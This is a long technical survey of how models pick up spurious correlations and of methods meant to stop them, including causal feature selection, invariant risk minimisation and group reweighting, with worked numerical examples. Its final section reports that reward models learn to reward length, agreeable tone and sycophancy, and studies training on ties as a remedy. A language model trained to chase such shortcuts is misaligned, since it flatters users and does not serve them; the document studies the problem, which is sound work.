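The term "causal features" can also refer to a different set of features. In *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning*, Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues (2024) recommend causal features partly because they should keep working in new environments. But they define these features as the label's Markov blanket, which contains its direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. This set includes the tissues, so the worst-case guarantee does not apply to it.

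### Causal features on sixteen real tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal features help in practice, using 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset is a table about people or institutions, with some environments for training and others for testing. For example, the income task tests on a different region of the United States, and the diabetes task on people of a different race.

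The researchers sorted the features using published research and, for two hospital tasks, a medical practitioner's advice. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affects the label and the label is unlikely to affect it. A wider "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly affect the label, including those the label may also affect. Of the 25 features in the diabetes task, four were causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. The arguably causal set had 17, including weight, diet and exercise. Six others, such as high blood pressure, were probably effects of diabetes.

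For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained between 12 and 23 kinds of model, tried 50 settings of each, and chose among the settings by in-distribution accuracy. They trained about 42,000 models for the main experiments.

In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. Models with the arguably causal features also did at least as well as models with only the strictly causal ones in all 16. In seven tasks, models with only causal features often did little more than predict the more common label.

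A model with high accuracy could still lose much of it between environments, so Nastl and Hardt also compared the drops in accuracy. The drop was significantly smaller with all features than with only causal features in seven tasks. The causal features had the smaller drop only in predicting hospital deaths, where the model achieved this by always predicting the more common outcome.

Five tasks had features that were probably effects of the label. Adding these to the causal features also improved out-of-distribution accuracy in all five tasks, even though on their own they predicted no better than a constant guess in-distribution and, in two tasks, did extremely badly in the new environment.

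In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) applied the same sorting to eight of the tasks. The table shows their average accuracy for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and for a simple neural network.

| Features | XGBoost, in-distribution | XGBoost, out-of-distribution | Neural network, in-distribution | Neural network, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
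| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 69.7% |
| Arguably causal (includes causal) | 84.8% | 76.7% | 81.9% | 73.8% |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 83.6% | 73.3% |

XGBoost gains 7.1 points out-of-distribution when it uses all features instead of only the causal ones, and 6.8 of those points come from the arguably causal features. The neural network does half a point better without the remaining features. These results are strong evidence against using only the few features that are certainly causes, but weaker evidence for adding features that are clearly not causes. The averages come from five random settings per model, so differences of half a point mean little.

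Using an algorithm to search the data for causes, instead of sorting the features by hand, did not work well either. The PC algorithm, a standard method of this kind, found causes in only four of the 14 tasks on which Nastl and Hardt ran it. For unemployment, one of the two supposed causes it found was the number of weeks a person had worked.

### Why the causal features did worse

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that these results do not test the theory. For three tasks with large differences between the two kinds of model, they checked which features' relation to the label changed between environments. Nastl and Hardt had classified many of the features with the largest changes as causal or arguably causal, including race and place of birth for income. For many non-causal features, the relation hardly changed.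 Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the supposed causes were either wrongly classified or affected by hidden variables, and that models with all the features did better because they could use the stable non-causal ones.

They also ran a simulation in which the weights of the non-causal features either stayed the same or changed sign in the test data. The model with all features did better when the weights stayed the same, and the causal model did better when they changed sign. This confirms the effect of a sign change but does not show how often such changes happen.

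Nastl and Hardt had anticipated part of this criticism. They repeated the tests after removing one causal feature at a time and adding one feature at a time to the arguably causal set, in separate checks. They also tried 500 random subsets of features on each of 14 tasks. Only a few subsets, all in one task, did significantly better than the full set. These checks could miss a good subset if many features were misclassified, since even 23 features have about 8 million subsets.

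The exceptional task was to predict whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. The model was more accurate in new schools when it was not given the skill that the question tested, although the skill clearly affects the answer. The mix of skills differed a lot between schools, so a possible explanation is that questions in the new schools tested skills that were rare in the training data. This would violate Vuong and colleagues' condition that training must cover all values of the cause.

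The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory and doubt that ordinary tables of data meet its assumptions, and Machlanski and colleagues show how these tables fail to meet them. Both also expect causal features to win only when the shift is large. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, they won only when the shift affected nothing but the effects of the label, and even then it had to be strong. That is what happened with the free tissues. (Whether the standard test datasets contain such shifts at all is a separate problem.)

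Another explanation, from Reddy and colleagues, is that an unrecorded cause differs between environments. Suppose that take-up of food stamps equals a household's need plus the generosity of its state's welfare rules, and that the data record need but not generosity, which has variance 1. Public health coverage does not cause take-up, but it equals generosity plus noise with variance 0.25. Using need alone gives a mean squared error of 1, and adding coverage reduces it to 0.2. In a new state where generosity is on average 2 units higher, the error rises to 5 with need alone but to 0.36 with both features. Here the non-causal feature makes the model more robust because it carries information about generosity, which is what changed.

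This mechanism is plausible, and stand-ins for a hidden cause did reduce the error in Reddy and colleagues' simulations. Their evidence that it explains the real tasks is weaker. They estimate how much the relation between features and label changes across environments, and get values close to 2 for seven of the eight tasks. With a yes-or-no label this quantity cannot exceed 1 bit, so the estimates cannot be right.

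The choice depends on the kind of change a developer expects. If the model will be used in another state or school much like those in the data, the results on the 16 tasks support using all the features. If someone may directly change a feature that does not cause the label, for example through a new policy on when to order a test, the worst-case argument matters more.

### Keeping a feature as context

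A model can keep a correlated feature and rely on it mainly when the core feature is unclear. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence, and a sharp image of a boat adds 5 points for "boat" while the background adds or subtracts 1. A boat in a repair shed scores 5 − 1 = 4, so the classifier still recognises it. If fog reduces the evidence from the shape to 0.3, the background determines the label, and the same weights lead the classifier to label a vague outline on blue water as a boat.

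In *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested whether image models behave like this. They pasted objects onto coloured backgrounds or photographs of scenes, usually matching each kind of object with its own kind of background. One test paired sharp objects with unrelated backgrounds, and the other kept the usual backgrounds but distorted the objects with effects such as blur, fog and snow.

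Across 170 models for each dataset, those that were more accurate on objects with unrelated backgrounds tended to be less accurate on distorted objects. The correlation between the two accuracies was −0.94 with coloured backgrounds and −0.88 with scenes. Five training methods meant to make models ignore the background all did worse than standard training on distorted objects with coloured backgrounds, and four of the five did worse with scenes. A developer who tests these methods only on unrelated backgrounds would not detect their lower accuracy on distorted objects.

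Ying and colleagues argue that to do well on both tests, a model needs to hold information about the object and the background in separate subspaces, meaning perpendicular sets of directions in its internal activations. It also needs to give the object a large weight and the background a small one. Separate subspaces make it possible to change one weight without changing the other.

One experiment tested the role of separation by rotating the activations of trained models so that the object's subspace overlapped more with the background's. Accuracy on unrelated backgrounds fell from 43.2% to 35.3%, but accuracy on distorted objects rose from 82.5% to 87.4%. The overlap therefore made the models rely more on the background, which helped when the object was distorted. Separation affects the balance between the two tests, but this result does not show that a model needs separation to do well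 on both.

Their own training method did slightly better than standard training on the scenes. It added images with random backgrounds and images of backgrounds alone, for which the model had to name the scene. Accuracy rose from 35.4% to 36.8% on unrelated backgrounds and from 71.9% to 73.9% on distorted objects. With coloured backgrounds, the method gained about 14 points on the unrelated-background test but lost 3 on the distorted-object test.

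### Adjusting the weight in a new environment

A small fixed weight on the background limits the damage when it is misleading, but the weight doesn't adapt if the background becomes more or less reliable. To adjust the weight, the developer has to learn how the background now relates to the label, often without new labels.

The core feature can substitute for labels. In the example with the two noisy measurements, the core feature is y plus independent noise, so its covariance with the spurious feature equals the spurious feature's covariance with y. That covariance is 1 in training. If it is −1 in a new batch of unlabelled data, the relation has reversed, and the developer can change the weight on the spurious feature from 2/3 to −2/3, which brings the error back to 0.17. If 15% of the cases in the batch are reversed, the covariance is 0.7, and the best weights are 0.38 on the core feature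 and 0.35 on the spurious one.

Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, developed a method of this kind for classification. Suppose a classifier that uses only shape is right for 75% of zeros and 75% of ones, and the two digits are equally common. In a new office, only 10% of the red digits are ones, but nobody has labelled them. The method works as follows:

1. The shape classifier guesses a label for every image. Among the red digits, it calls 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 30% ones.
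2. The developer corrects this figure for the classifier's known error rate. If ε₀ and ε₁ are its accuracies on zeros and ones, the true share of ones is (0.30 + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1) = 0.05 / 0.5 = 10%.
3. The model combines the evidence from shape and colour. For a red digit shaped like a one, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of "one" from the shape and 9 to 1 against it from the colour. Together they are 3 to 1 against, so the model answers "zero".

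The combined model is right 90% of the time, although the shape classifier that supplied its labels is right only 75% of the time. (The actual method uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its single best guesses, and it estimates ε₀ and ε₁ from those probabilities.)

Standard training reached 27.9% accuracy on a version of the coloured digits in which colour was misleading in the test data. Eastwood and colleagues' model reached 70.6% before it adjusted its use of colour and 88.1% afterwards. A model trained on labelled test data reached 89.9%.

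The method assumes that the shape classifier is better than chance and that its probabilities are accurate in the new environment. It also assumes that shape and colour are independent once the label is known. If poor light made ones look like zeros and also made red look like blue, the classifier's mistakes would be correlated with colour, and the correction could give the wrong answer. The method can still work when the independence assumption fails. In a simulation where the core feature directly affected the spurious one, adjustment raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%.

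The gains were smaller on real images. When models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons were tested on sketches, adjustment raised accuracy from 69.7% to 71.8%. On the tissue slides from a new hospital, all the methods performed about equally well once properly tuned.

The adjustment also works on a batch of data, so it helps most when a whole office changes its pens. If only a few cases in a batch are reversed, the model can only reduce its overall reliance on colour. The adjustment needs a stable predictor to start from, which is hard to get when nobody knows in advance which features are stable.

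## Using several environments to find the stable feature

Data from several environments can help identify the stable features. An environment is a source of data, such as a hospital, a year or an office, and the strength of a spurious correlation may differ between environments. If one feature has the same relation to the label in every environment but another feature's relation varies, a model that relies on the second feature is more likely to fail in a new environment.

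Suppose two offices send equal numbers of images of badly written digits. A rule that uses shape is right for 75% of the images from each office. A rule that uses colour is right for 80% from the first office and 90% from the second. The colour rule is therefore right for 85% of the pooled data, so standard training favours it. Training to maximise accuracy in the worst office would also favour colour, because the colour rule's lowest accuracy, 80%, is still higher than 75%. The only evidence against using colour is that the colour rule's accuracy differs between the offices.

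Pooling data from different environments removes the evidence of which correlations are stable across them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives MNIST as an example. Its digits came from different writers under different conditions, but its makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Splitting the shuffled data at random does not recover the original environments, because both parts have the same correlations.

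Separate environments don't help if the spurious correlation is equally strong in all of them. If colour matched the digit 90% of the time in both offices, it would look as stable as shape.

### Testing every set of features

Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, turns this comparison into a statistical test. Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2023), in *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types*, extend it to outcomes such as survival times. The procedure has three steps:

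1. For every set of features, including the empty set, fit a model that predicts the label from that set alone.
2. Test whether the model's errors are related to the environment. If the test finds no relation, the set passes.
3. Return the features that belong to every set that passed.

The earlier example, in which pollen causes sneezing and sneezing causes tissue use, shows how this works. The first town has the same variances as before. In a second town, the average pollen is 2 units higher, and free tissues raise tissue use by 2 units at any level of sneezing. With unlimited data, these are the best predictions of sneezing from pollen P and tissue use T:

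| Features in the set | First town | Second town | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | No |
| Pollen | P | P | Yes |
| Tissues | ⅔T | ⅔T − ⅔ | No |
| Both | ½P + ½T | ½P + ½T − 1 | No |

The procedure selects pollen. The model with both features has half the error of the pollen model within each town, but it fails because the same pollen and tissue use are associated with less sneezing in the second town.

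The procedure rarely returns a feature that is not a cause. If the test wrongly rejects a stable set 5% of the time, the set of true causes passes 95% of the time. When it does, the intersection of all the sets that pass contains no feature that isn't a cause. This assumes that the model has the right form, that the data include all the direct causes, and that the environment neither affects the label directly nor results from it.

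However, the procedure can miss causes. If the average pollen had been the same in both towns, average sneezing would have been too. The empty set would then have passed, and the output would have been empty. The output would also be empty for the digits if the label causes the shape and zeros are equally common in every office. Shape would be a good core feature, but the procedure would leave it out because it isn't a cause of the label.

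### Why correlated features leave the output empty

A feature drops out of the result as soon as one passing set lacks it, and a close stand-in for the feature can make such a set pass. Suppose the data also include readings from a rooftop pollen counter, which equal the pollen in the street plus a little noise. Only the street pollen causes sneezing. If the two have a correlation of ρ within each town, the best prediction from the counter alone differs between the towns by

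2(1 − ρ²)

where 2 is the difference in average pollen and 1 − ρ² is again the unexplained share. At a correlation of 0.9 the difference is 0.38, and data on about 240 people would make it twice its standard error, which gives the test roughly an even chance of detecting it. At 0.99 the difference is 0.04, and the same chance of detection takes about 20,000 people.

With fewer people, the counter alone and the street pollen alone will each usually pass. These two sets have no feature in common, so the output is empty. That isn't wrong, but it doesn't help the developer choose between the two features.

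The number of sets is another obstacle. With d features there are 2^d sets to test, which is 256 for eight features, about a million for 20, and about 10^602 for the 2,000 numbers in an image of a coloured digit. A developer who already knows some of the causes can reduce the number of tests by including those causes in every set. But even unlimited computing power would not find "shape" in an image this way, because no set of pixels corresponds to it.

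Kook and colleagues applied the procedure to SUPPORT2, a dataset of 9,105 critically ill adults in hospital, to look for features that affect how long patients survive. They used eight features and treated the number of other illnesses a patient had as the environment. A model with all eight features clearly failed a test for stability. Every set of features that passed contained both cancer and age, so the procedure returned those two.

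The other six features dropped out, including the coma score and the disease group. The disease group has categories for lung and colon cancer, so it overlaps with the cancer feature. Some sets without the coma score passed, with p-values up to 0.24, but this does not show that a coma has no effect on survival.

The choice of environment is also open to doubt. Kook and colleagues point out that if an unrecorded illness directly affected survival, no set should pass, given enough data. That seems quite possible for such ill patients, so some sets may have passed only because the test was too weak to reject them. The researchers also tried about ten real datasets and often found that either every set passed or none did, and the output is empty in both cases.

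### Learning a stable representation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, avoids the search through sets. It trains a model to compute its own features from the input, called a representation, and requires that one final classifier be the best possible for those features in every environment. If Φ is the representation, w the classifier and Rᵉ the average loss in environment e, the objective is

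minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where w must minimise Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in every environment e

This is hard to compute, because checking the condition means training a separate classifier for each environment. In the practical version, Φ produces the prediction score directly, and w is a single number that multiplies the score:

minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²]

The slope is zero if making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in that environment. The strength of the penalty is λ.

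With the logistic loss, the best score for a rule that is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). For the shape rule this is 1.10 in both offices, so its penalty is zero. For the colour rule it is 1.39 in the first office and 2.20 in the second. Standard training would give the colour rule a score of 1.73, which is overconfident in the first office and underconfident in the second. At that score the slopes are 0.087 and −0.087, so the penalty is 0.015λ. Before the penalty, the colour rule's total loss is 0.85, compared with 1.12 for the shape rule, so the shape rule has the lower objective once λ exceeds about 19.

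Arjovsky and colleagues used MNIST to build a dataset with these percentages. They trained a model to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but flipped a random quarter of the labels so that shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

| Model | Accuracy in the training environments | Accuracy in the test environment |
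|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM lowered accuracy by nearly 17 points in the training environments and raised it by almost 50 in the test environment. Its test accuracy came within about six points of that of a model with no access to colour, although IRM had no information identifying colour as the problem.

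Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version can miss a stable relation even in simple problems very close to the ones that motivated it, and can then do worse in new environments than standard training. They attribute this to the gap between the practical penalty and the original condition. They also found the method extremely sensitive to which examples are in the sample. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that with too little data per environment, the penalty can be close to zero even though the model has not found the stable relation.

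### How many environments are enough

The two offices differed in one spurious feature, colour. With more spurious features, a model can combine them so that their variations cancel and the combination looks stable. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves how many environments it takes to rule this out in a linear model with unlimited data.

In their model the label is +1 or −1, and every feature is a bell-shaped variable whose average changes sign with the label. The averages of the core features are the same in every environment, while those of the d spurious features vary. The theorem has two parts:

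- With more than d environments, every useful linear predictor that meets IRM's condition ignores the spurious features. This excludes some special coincidences, such as an environment whose averages are a mixture of the others'.
- With d or fewer environments whose averages are linearly independent, some predictor that uses the spurious features also meets the condition, and it has a lower training error than the best predictor without them.

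In the second case, IRM therefore chooses a predictor that uses the spurious features.

With two environments, two spurious features can each look unstable while their sum looks stable. Suppose every feature has variance 1. When the label is +1, the core feature averages ½ in both environments. The spurious features z₁ and z₂ average 1 and 0 in the first environment, and 0 and 1 in the second. Each spurious feature on its own is useful in only one environment, so it looks unstable. But z₁ + z₂ has an average of 1 and a variance of 2 in both. If a model uses only the core feature and this sum, its best rule in either environment is to add the two and answer +1 if the total is positive.

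Now suppose that z₁ and z₂ both average −1 in a new environment when the label is +1.

| Predictor | Accuracy in either training environment | Accuracy in the new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 69% | 69% |
| Core feature + z₁ + z₂ | 81% | 19% |

A third training environment in which both spurious features average 1 would reveal the problem, because the sum would average 2 there and its best weight would double. No other combination of z₁ and z₂ has the same average in all three environments, so only the core feature would remain. But if both spurious features averaged ½ in the third environment, the sum would still average 1 and would again appear stable. Adding more environments of that kind would not help, so a developer needs enough environments that vary in different ways.

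The number of environments the theorem requires depends on the number of independent spurious features, which may be far smaller than the number of input values. A hundred background pixels that always turn blue together act as one feature, so two environments can be enough, whereas a hundred that vary separately require 101. The coloured-digit experiment fits this count, with one spurious feature and two environments, although the theorem does not apply to the neural network used there.

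Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the result in a simulation with six spurious features. With fewer than six environments, IRM did about as badly as standard training when the spurious relations reversed. With exactly six, it occasionally found the stable predictor, and with seven or more it did far better. Training was unstable and often ended at the same solution as standard training unless they tuned the penalty and the learning rate carefully.

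For non-linear models, having more training environments than spurious features may not be enough to find a stable predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the core features on inputs like those in the training environments, but also uses the spurious ones on all other inputs. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious features grows, so its score on the objective is almost the same as a stable predictor's. In an environment different enough from the training ones, it makes almost the same predictions as a model from standard training. The researchers prove that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it.

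### Shortcuts in text from three different causes

A spurious feature can become correlated with the label because the label produces it, because a hidden confounder affects both, or because of how the data was selected. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested whether IRM works equally well in all three cases. They used DistilBERT, a small language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and trained only a linear classifier on them. The tasks were to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, the topic of a news article, and whether a film description was for a thriller or a romance.

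They created each shortcut in two training environments and reversed it in the test environment:

| Cause of the shortcut | What they did | First environment | Second environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" that matched the label | 70% | 90% | 0% |
| Confounder | Let a hidden variable influence the label, and inserted a word that matched the variable | 99% | 90% | 0% |
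| Selection | Chose texts whose length or star rating fitted the label | 70% | 90% | 0% |

IRM had higher test accuracy than standard training in all nine combinations of task and cause. The next table lists both accuracies, with standard training first.

| Cause of the shortcut | Book reviews | News | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounder | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
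| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

On texts with the usual correlations, IRM lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points. Its advantage on the reversed test grew as the text itself became less predictive of the label. Grunenwald and colleagues raised the share of randomly changed labels from zero to 25% in one set of runs on the book reviews, using a shortcut derived from the label. Standard training fell from 41.2% to 6.1% on the reversed test, while IRM stayed at about 67%.

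These numbers are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the penalty strength by accuracy on reversed data, which a developer would not normally have. The confounder results are also inconsistent. In the runs that compared penalty strengths, standard training beat IRM in every confounder setting, for example by 75.2% to 72.3% on book reviews, although the paper's text describes IRM as consistently better. Until someone resolves this, the results for the other two causes are safer to rely on.

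The experiments also met two conditions that real data may not. First, the strength of the shortcut differed between environments. When Grunenwald and colleagues made it equal, IRM did no better than standard training, and IRM's accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew. Second, the relation between the core feature and the label stayed the same. If the hidden variable's own effect on the label changes between environments, there may be no stable predictor.

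A change in how common each label is can also break the second condition. Suppose a shape classifier is right for 75% of zeros and 75% of ones in every office. In an office where half the digits are ones, a digit shaped like a one has a 75% chance of being a one. In an office where 90% of the digits are ones, the chance is 96%. The relation between shape and label then looks unstable, and IRM would penalise the core feature. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this by keeping the classes balanced.

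They also tested two shortcuts closer to those in ordinary text. In short biographies, names and pronouns reveal gender, which often predicts profession. They resampled the biographies so that the person's gender was the usual one for the profession in 99% of one environment and 80% of the other, and changed a quarter of the training labels at random to make the model more likely to rely on gender. When they reversed the relation between gender and profession in the test, the average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43.4% with standard training and 78.8% with IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing.

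In the other test, 5% of the film reviews used for training had an actor's name added. Morgan Freeman's name went with positive reviews and Adam Sandler's with negative ones, always in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. The table shows overall test accuracy and how much accuracy fell when a test review contained the misleading name.

| Training | Overall accuracy | Points lost on negative reviews | Points lost on positive reviews |
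|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRM, penalty 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRM, penalty 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 |

The mild penalty reduced the model's reliance on names without lowering its accuracy, but most of the reliance remained. With the strong penalty, the model still lost almost 15 points on negative reviews, while it had become more accurate on positive reviews when they contained Sandler's name. The same penalty therefore affected the two names differently, but the average loss was only 4.9 points, which made the model look nearly independent of the names.

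### Comparisons with standard training

Earlier comparisons were less favourable to IRM. Grunenwald and colleagues cite WILDS, a 2021 collection of tests with naturally differing environments, on which IRM had no consistent advantage over standard training. Another 2021 study tested IRM on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. It found little benefit when the environments were ordinary genres of text, but IRM did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

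The 2026 results fit this pattern. IRM's large gains came when researchers knew the shortcut and set its strength in each environment. There was one main shortcut and the classifier was linear, so the conditions were close to those in which two environments should be enough. Grunenwald and colleagues leave open whether IRM would beat standard training when the environments are existing groupings, such as hospitals or years, or when a developer trains the whole language model. They also did not compare IRM with other methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts.

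IRM does not need a label for the shortcut in each example, which helps when a developer suspects that hospitals differ but does not know how. But a developer who knows the shortcut well enough to build the environments could often label the groups or edit some examples instead.

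## Adding examples in which the features disagree

Suppose a developer has 10,000 coloured digits, and the colour matches the digit in 99% of them. Only the other 100 images can separate shape from colour. The correlation between shape and colour is 0.98, so the share of the variance in colour that shape doesn't explain, 1 − ρ², is 0.0396. The variance of the colour weight in ordinary regression is therefore σ²/(10,000 × 0.0396) = σ²/396. The 10,000 images estimate the colour weight only as precisely as 396 images with random colours would.

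The developer can collect more images or give the 100 odd ones more weight in training.

| Change | Variance of the colour weight |
|---|---|
| None | σ²/396 |
| Add 10,000 images of the same kind | σ²/792 |
| Add 100 odd images | σ²/784 |
| Count each odd image 99 times | σ²/396 |

Deliberately collecting 100 odd images helps almost as much as collecting 10,000 ordinary ones. Counting each odd image 99 times has no effect here, because the estimate depends only on each group's average, which repetition does not change. Software that treats the copies as new images would report a variance of σ²/19,800, making the standard error look seven times smaller than it is.

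Upweighting does help when something else pushes the model towards colour. In the weighted data, colour and shape agree half the time, so their correlation is zero. A ridge penalty then moves no weight onto colour, and colour no longer helps the model infer the details of a blurred shape. Upweighting can therefore remove a bias without adding evidence. Sagawa and colleagues found that it loses its effect in a model large enough to fit every example. It also requires at least some images in which colour and shape disagree.

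Adding images can introduce a new correlation. Suppose the developer makes red 0s and blue 1s with a recolouring tool that leaves a faint halo around the strokes. A network could fit every image with the rule "go by the colour, but reverse it if there is a halo", but it would then misread a red 0 that has no halo. If the developer also ran some ordinary images through the tool without changing their colour, that rule would no longer fit all the training images.

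### Three ways to use a few odd examples

Researchers still compare new methods with three procedures published between 2019 and 2022. All three give the minority group more influence, but they need different labels and make different assumptions about what the network has learned.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, which minimises the loss on the group where the model performs worst. It needs a group label for every training example. For the digits, the groups are the four combinations of digit and colour.

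1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Measure the average loss of each group on a batch of examples.
3. Multiply each group's weight by e^(step size × loss), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the network using the weighted sum of the group losses, and return to step 2.

If two groups start with weights of 0.5 each and have losses of 0.1 and 2, one round with a step size of 0.5 changes their weights to 0.28 and 0.72.

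Maximising accuracy in the worst group can favour either rule, depending on how the images are grouped. With the badly written digits from two offices, grouping by office favours the colour rule, which gets 80% right in its worst office, compared with 75% for the shape rule. Grouping by digit and colour favours the shape rule, because the colour rule misclassifies every image whose colour doesn't match its digit, while the shape rule gets 75% of them right.

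Group DRO trains the whole network, so the network does not need to have learned the core feature beforehand. But because the method works by reweighting examples, developers using it on a large network need a strong penalty or early stopping to keep the network from fitting every training example. The method can also go wrong if one group has more mislabelled examples, because training then concentrates on fitting the wrong labels.

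Just Train Twice, by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), does without group labels for the training data.

1. Train a network in the standard way for a short time.
2. List the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second network from the start, counting each listed example many times.
4. Choose the length of the first run and the number of repeats by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which does need group labels.

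This assumes that the first network relies on the spurious feature and has not yet memorised the exceptions. In the ideal case, its mistakes are the 100 odd images. But if a random 2% of the labels are wrong, a network that relies on colour will make 296 mistakes: 98 odd images with correct labels and 198 ordinary images with wrong ones. Two-thirds of the examples that the second network sees many times will then have the wrong label. If the first network has instead learned shape, its mistakes will mostly be poorly written digits.

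Deep Feature Reweighting, by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), retrains only the last layer.

1. Train the network on all the data in the standard way.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Collect a small set of examples in which all groups are the same size, preferably examples that the network has not seen.
4. Fit a new last layer to this set, with a penalty on its weights.

Only the small set needs group labels. With 100 odd digits, it can contain at most 200 examples, but ResNet-50 passes 2,048 numbers to its last layer, so the penalty strongly affects the result. A developer who uses all 100 odd digits for retraining has none left for testing.

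The frozen layers must already represent the core feature in a form that a linear layer can use. Researchers found separate neurons for the two features, which suggests that trained networks often do this, but a network that stopped training early may not. Suppose the frozen layers' only information about shape is a number equal to ±0.1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. A last layer that uses only this number is right for 54% of the digits, and a larger weight doesn't help because it magnifies the noise too.

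Fazla and Hashemi compare these procedures with their own method, which selects 10% of the training data. The table gives worst-group accuracy. MetaShift and UrbanCars-B are two more collections of photographs. Colour matches the class in 99.5% of these coloured digits.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, balanced classes | None | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
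| Standard training, balanced groups | Training and validation | 90.0% | 81.5% | 75.7% | 74.5% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 58.7% | 74.1% | 71.3% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.0% | 74.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Validation | 92.1% | 74.2% | 75.2% | 77.5% |
| Fazla and Hashemi's selection | None | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

Fazla and Hashemi took the three older procedures' scores on Waterbirds and the coloured digits from the original papers or later ones. Those papers may have used different networks and tuning, so small differences in score mean little. Balancing the groups did at least as well as Group DRO on every dataset except Waterbirds, so a developer who has group labels should probably try balancing first.

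### How reward models learn to prefer length

A reward model scores answers to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train language models to give answers that people prefer. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked one as better. In the usual model of these choices, a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is A's score minus B's.

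Good answers are often longer or more agreeable than bad ones, so a reward model can learn to reward length or flattery. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy among the features that reward models exploit. The informative examples here are pairs in which the worse answer is longer or more flattering.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, derive how much weight such a feature gets. They analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Subtract the losing answer's quality and length from the winner's, and scale both differences so that their average squares are 1. Let μc be the average difference in quality, μs the average difference in length, and κ the average product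 of the two. If the score differences stay small, unlimited data give length a weight proportional to

2(μs − κμc) / (1 − κ²)

Here κ replaces ρ, so the denominator is a version of the unexplained share. When μc and μs are both 0.2 and κ is 0.6, quality and length each get a weight of 0.25. Adding more pairs of the same kind would not change these weights.

Moya and colleagues conclude that the weight on length is generally not zero if winners are longer on average or if length is correlated with quality. The exception is the redundant kind of correlation, in which length depends only on quality and unrelated noise. In that case μs equals κμc, which is 0.12 in the example, and the weight on length is zero. The problem arises when length is informative, for instance because the people comparing answers prefer long ones for their length, or because length is a sign of a kind of quality that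 the model cannot measure well.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features. A coin toss decides which answer counts as the winner. For a score difference of m, the average loss on a tie is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)], where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

This is 0.69 when m is zero and 1.13 when m is 2 or −2, so training pushes the two scores together. Since the answers are equally good, training can only do this by reducing the weight on the features in which they differ.

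If ties make up a share q of the data, and their average squared difference in length is t, Moya and colleagues' equations give length a weight of

2(μs − κμc) / (1 − κ² + tq/(1 − q))

The extra term acts like a ridge penalty on length alone. It moves weight from the spurious feature to the core one, whereas an ordinary ridge penalty does the opposite. If a quarter of the pairs are ties and t is 1, the weight on length in the example falls from 0.25 to 0.16, and the weight on quality rises from 0.25 to 0.30. If t is 5, the weight on length is 0.07 and the weight on quality is 0.36, so ties with a large contrast in length are more useful.

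Moya and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Other details, such as the age of the building and the size of the lobby, were only correlated with quality in the training data.

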